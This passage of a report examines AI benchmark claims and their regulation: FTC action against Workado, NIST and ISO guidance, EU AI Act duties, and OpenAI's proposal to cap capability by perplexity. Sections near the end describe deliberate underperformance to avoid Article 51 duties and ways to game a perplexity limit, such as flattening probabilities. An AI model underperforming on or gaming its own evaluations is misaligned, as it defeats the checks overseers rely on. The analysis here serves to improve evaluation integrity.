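The FTC alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had used blog posts and Wikipedia entries to make the tool accurate for ordinary users. The 98% figure might have been fair for student essays, but it became misleading when Workado sold the tool to people who wanted to check web pages. When a test is too narrow to support the claim made from it, Messick calls the problem construct underrepresentation. The FTC treated it as a consumer protection issue.

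After considering two public comments, the FTC approved the final order in August. Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for such evidence were still developing, but would probably involve information about how the company had trained and tested its model. Nobody yet knows, for instance, whether a score on a public benchmark with leaked questions would count.

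### Selective but true comparisons

Both companies had made claims that a measurement could show to be unsupported. Advertising law does much less to restrain a company that picks its best true result. ROC (2025) advertised itself as the "#1 Western vendor" in two of NIST's one-to-one categories, and said in the same passage that it was third in the world. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in "most of the tested scenarios" of the one-to-many test. Both claims can be true, and a buyer can check them against NIST's tables. But they are still advertisements, and neither company has any duty to lead with its worst category.

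A true statement can break American law if it leaves customers with a false impression about something that matters to them. The FTC could in principle have challenged a chart like xAI's for Grok 3, which compared one model's most common answer over 64 attempts with another's single attempts. But it would have had to show that the result missing from the chart misled buyers and affected their decisions, which is harder than showing that 98% was really 53%. The law also protects customers rather than the meaning of a test, so it does little to stop a company from describing a programming benchmark as a test of reasoning unless someone can show that a customer was deceived.

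The two orders changed what two small companies may say. There is no evidence so far that they changed how other companies advertise benchmark scores, and two cases are too few to expect much deterrence.

### Guidance and standards for language models

For leading language models, NIST has no equivalent of the face recognition tests. Its nearest attempt is the AI Technology Evaluation, which it opened in July 2026 to run models on secret data. According to the road map by NIST (2026), the programme started with three tests and results from one model, and should eventually grow to hundreds of tests. The first three cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones, and repeat that NIST does not endorse any product.

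NIST has drafted guidance for benchmarks that other people run. Its *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) gives advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST released the draft for comment in January 2026 and accepted responses until 31 March. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presented its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents behave.

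Other governments have started to cite the guide. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the international guidance for outside evaluators published in July, refers readers to it for advice on testing agents. The citation does not show that any evaluator has changed a method because of the guide.

In a companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST applied a method called a generalised linear mixed model to results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. This method can estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model, and NIST found that it often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods. If GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are a random sample of all the questions its authors might have written, then by the simplest formula a score of 80% has a margin of error of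 about 5.6 points either way, which is larger than some of the leads that companies regularly advertise.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards through a joint committee. Their most relevant document on scores, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), explains how to measure and compare systems that sort things into categories. It covers both metrics, such as accuracy, and precautions against leaks between training and test data. It suits a spam filter better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers rarely fall into fixed categories. NIST wants to speed up work on a broader standard. In March 2025 it began writing "zero drafts," early texts that standards bodies can use as a starting point, and it later published an outline for one on AI testing.

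ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it says little about how to look after a benchmark. Three of its provisions matter most here:

- Article 51 puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities," which the European Commission can assess partly through benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.
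- Article 55 requires the developers of those models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.
- Article 15 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to state the accuracy of their systems and the metrics they used. It also asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

The Act names no benchmark, which is probably wise given how quickly SWE-bench Verified went from recommended to abandoned. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators as the technology changes. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Biometric Update reports that EU negotiators have provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules.

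| Document | Binding? | Versions, retirement and claims | Demonstrated effect on benchmark use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | No | Advice on reporting results, but no procedure for retiring a benchmark | None so far, though other guidance cites it |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Only if a law or contract requires it | How to measure and report performance, but no rules on retirement | None so far |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | The Commission can update benchmarks, but the Act has no rules on advertised scores | None so far |
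| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the rules apply | Makers must state accuracy and metrics in the instructions for use | Too early |

None of these documents sets out when people should stop using a benchmark or who decides. San Joaquin and colleagues tried to set out both in their deprecation framework.

Companies want high scores for their advertisements, but Article 51 may also lead them to prefer lower ones if a high score brings extra legal duties. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and modest benchmark results would help its case. Most precautions against cheating are meant to prevent inflated scores and would do nothing about deliberate underperformance.

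### Perplexity as a limit on AI

An OpenAI proposal would create the same incentive on a larger scale. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. They suggested measuring progress towards a limit by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

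Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token at a time. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better predictions.

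Researchers like perplexity because it needs no exam questions or graders, and it tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more text. Models also can't easily saturate it as they did MMLU.

But perplexity, like BLEU, depends on how the text is split into tokens. If another model splits the same sentence into eight tokens and gives the whole sentence the same probability, 1/256, its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2. That is half the first model's perplexity, although both models predicted the sentence equally well. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but a binding limit would have to specify the correction as well as the text.

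Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and third objections are connected. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program, rather than for predicting text. It can make the model much more useful, and potentially more dangerous, without lowering its perplexity. A company close to the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and use its computers for reinforcement learning instead. The model's measured perplexity would stay within the limit while the ability it was supposed to track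 kept growing.

A developer could game perplexity even more simply by flattening the model's probabilities. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 80%, its perplexity is 1.25. Lowering that probability to 50% would raise the perplexity to 2, making the model look like a worse predictor. The token would still be the model's first choice, so the model could write exactly the same answers.

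The limit would apply to both Kaplan's company and OpenAI, so both have an interest in how the measure works. But his objections don't depend on that interest. They apply to the proposed use rather than to perplexity as a research tool, because researchers comparing two of their own models have no reason to flatten the probabilities.

Somebody would also have to run the test to enforce a limit. A neutral body could keep the text secret, as NIST does with its photographs, and run each model itself. It would need the model's probabilities for every token, which some companies don't reveal to outside evaluators. It would also have to confirm that the company was using the same model internally. NIST doesn't require such confirmation even from face recognition vendors.
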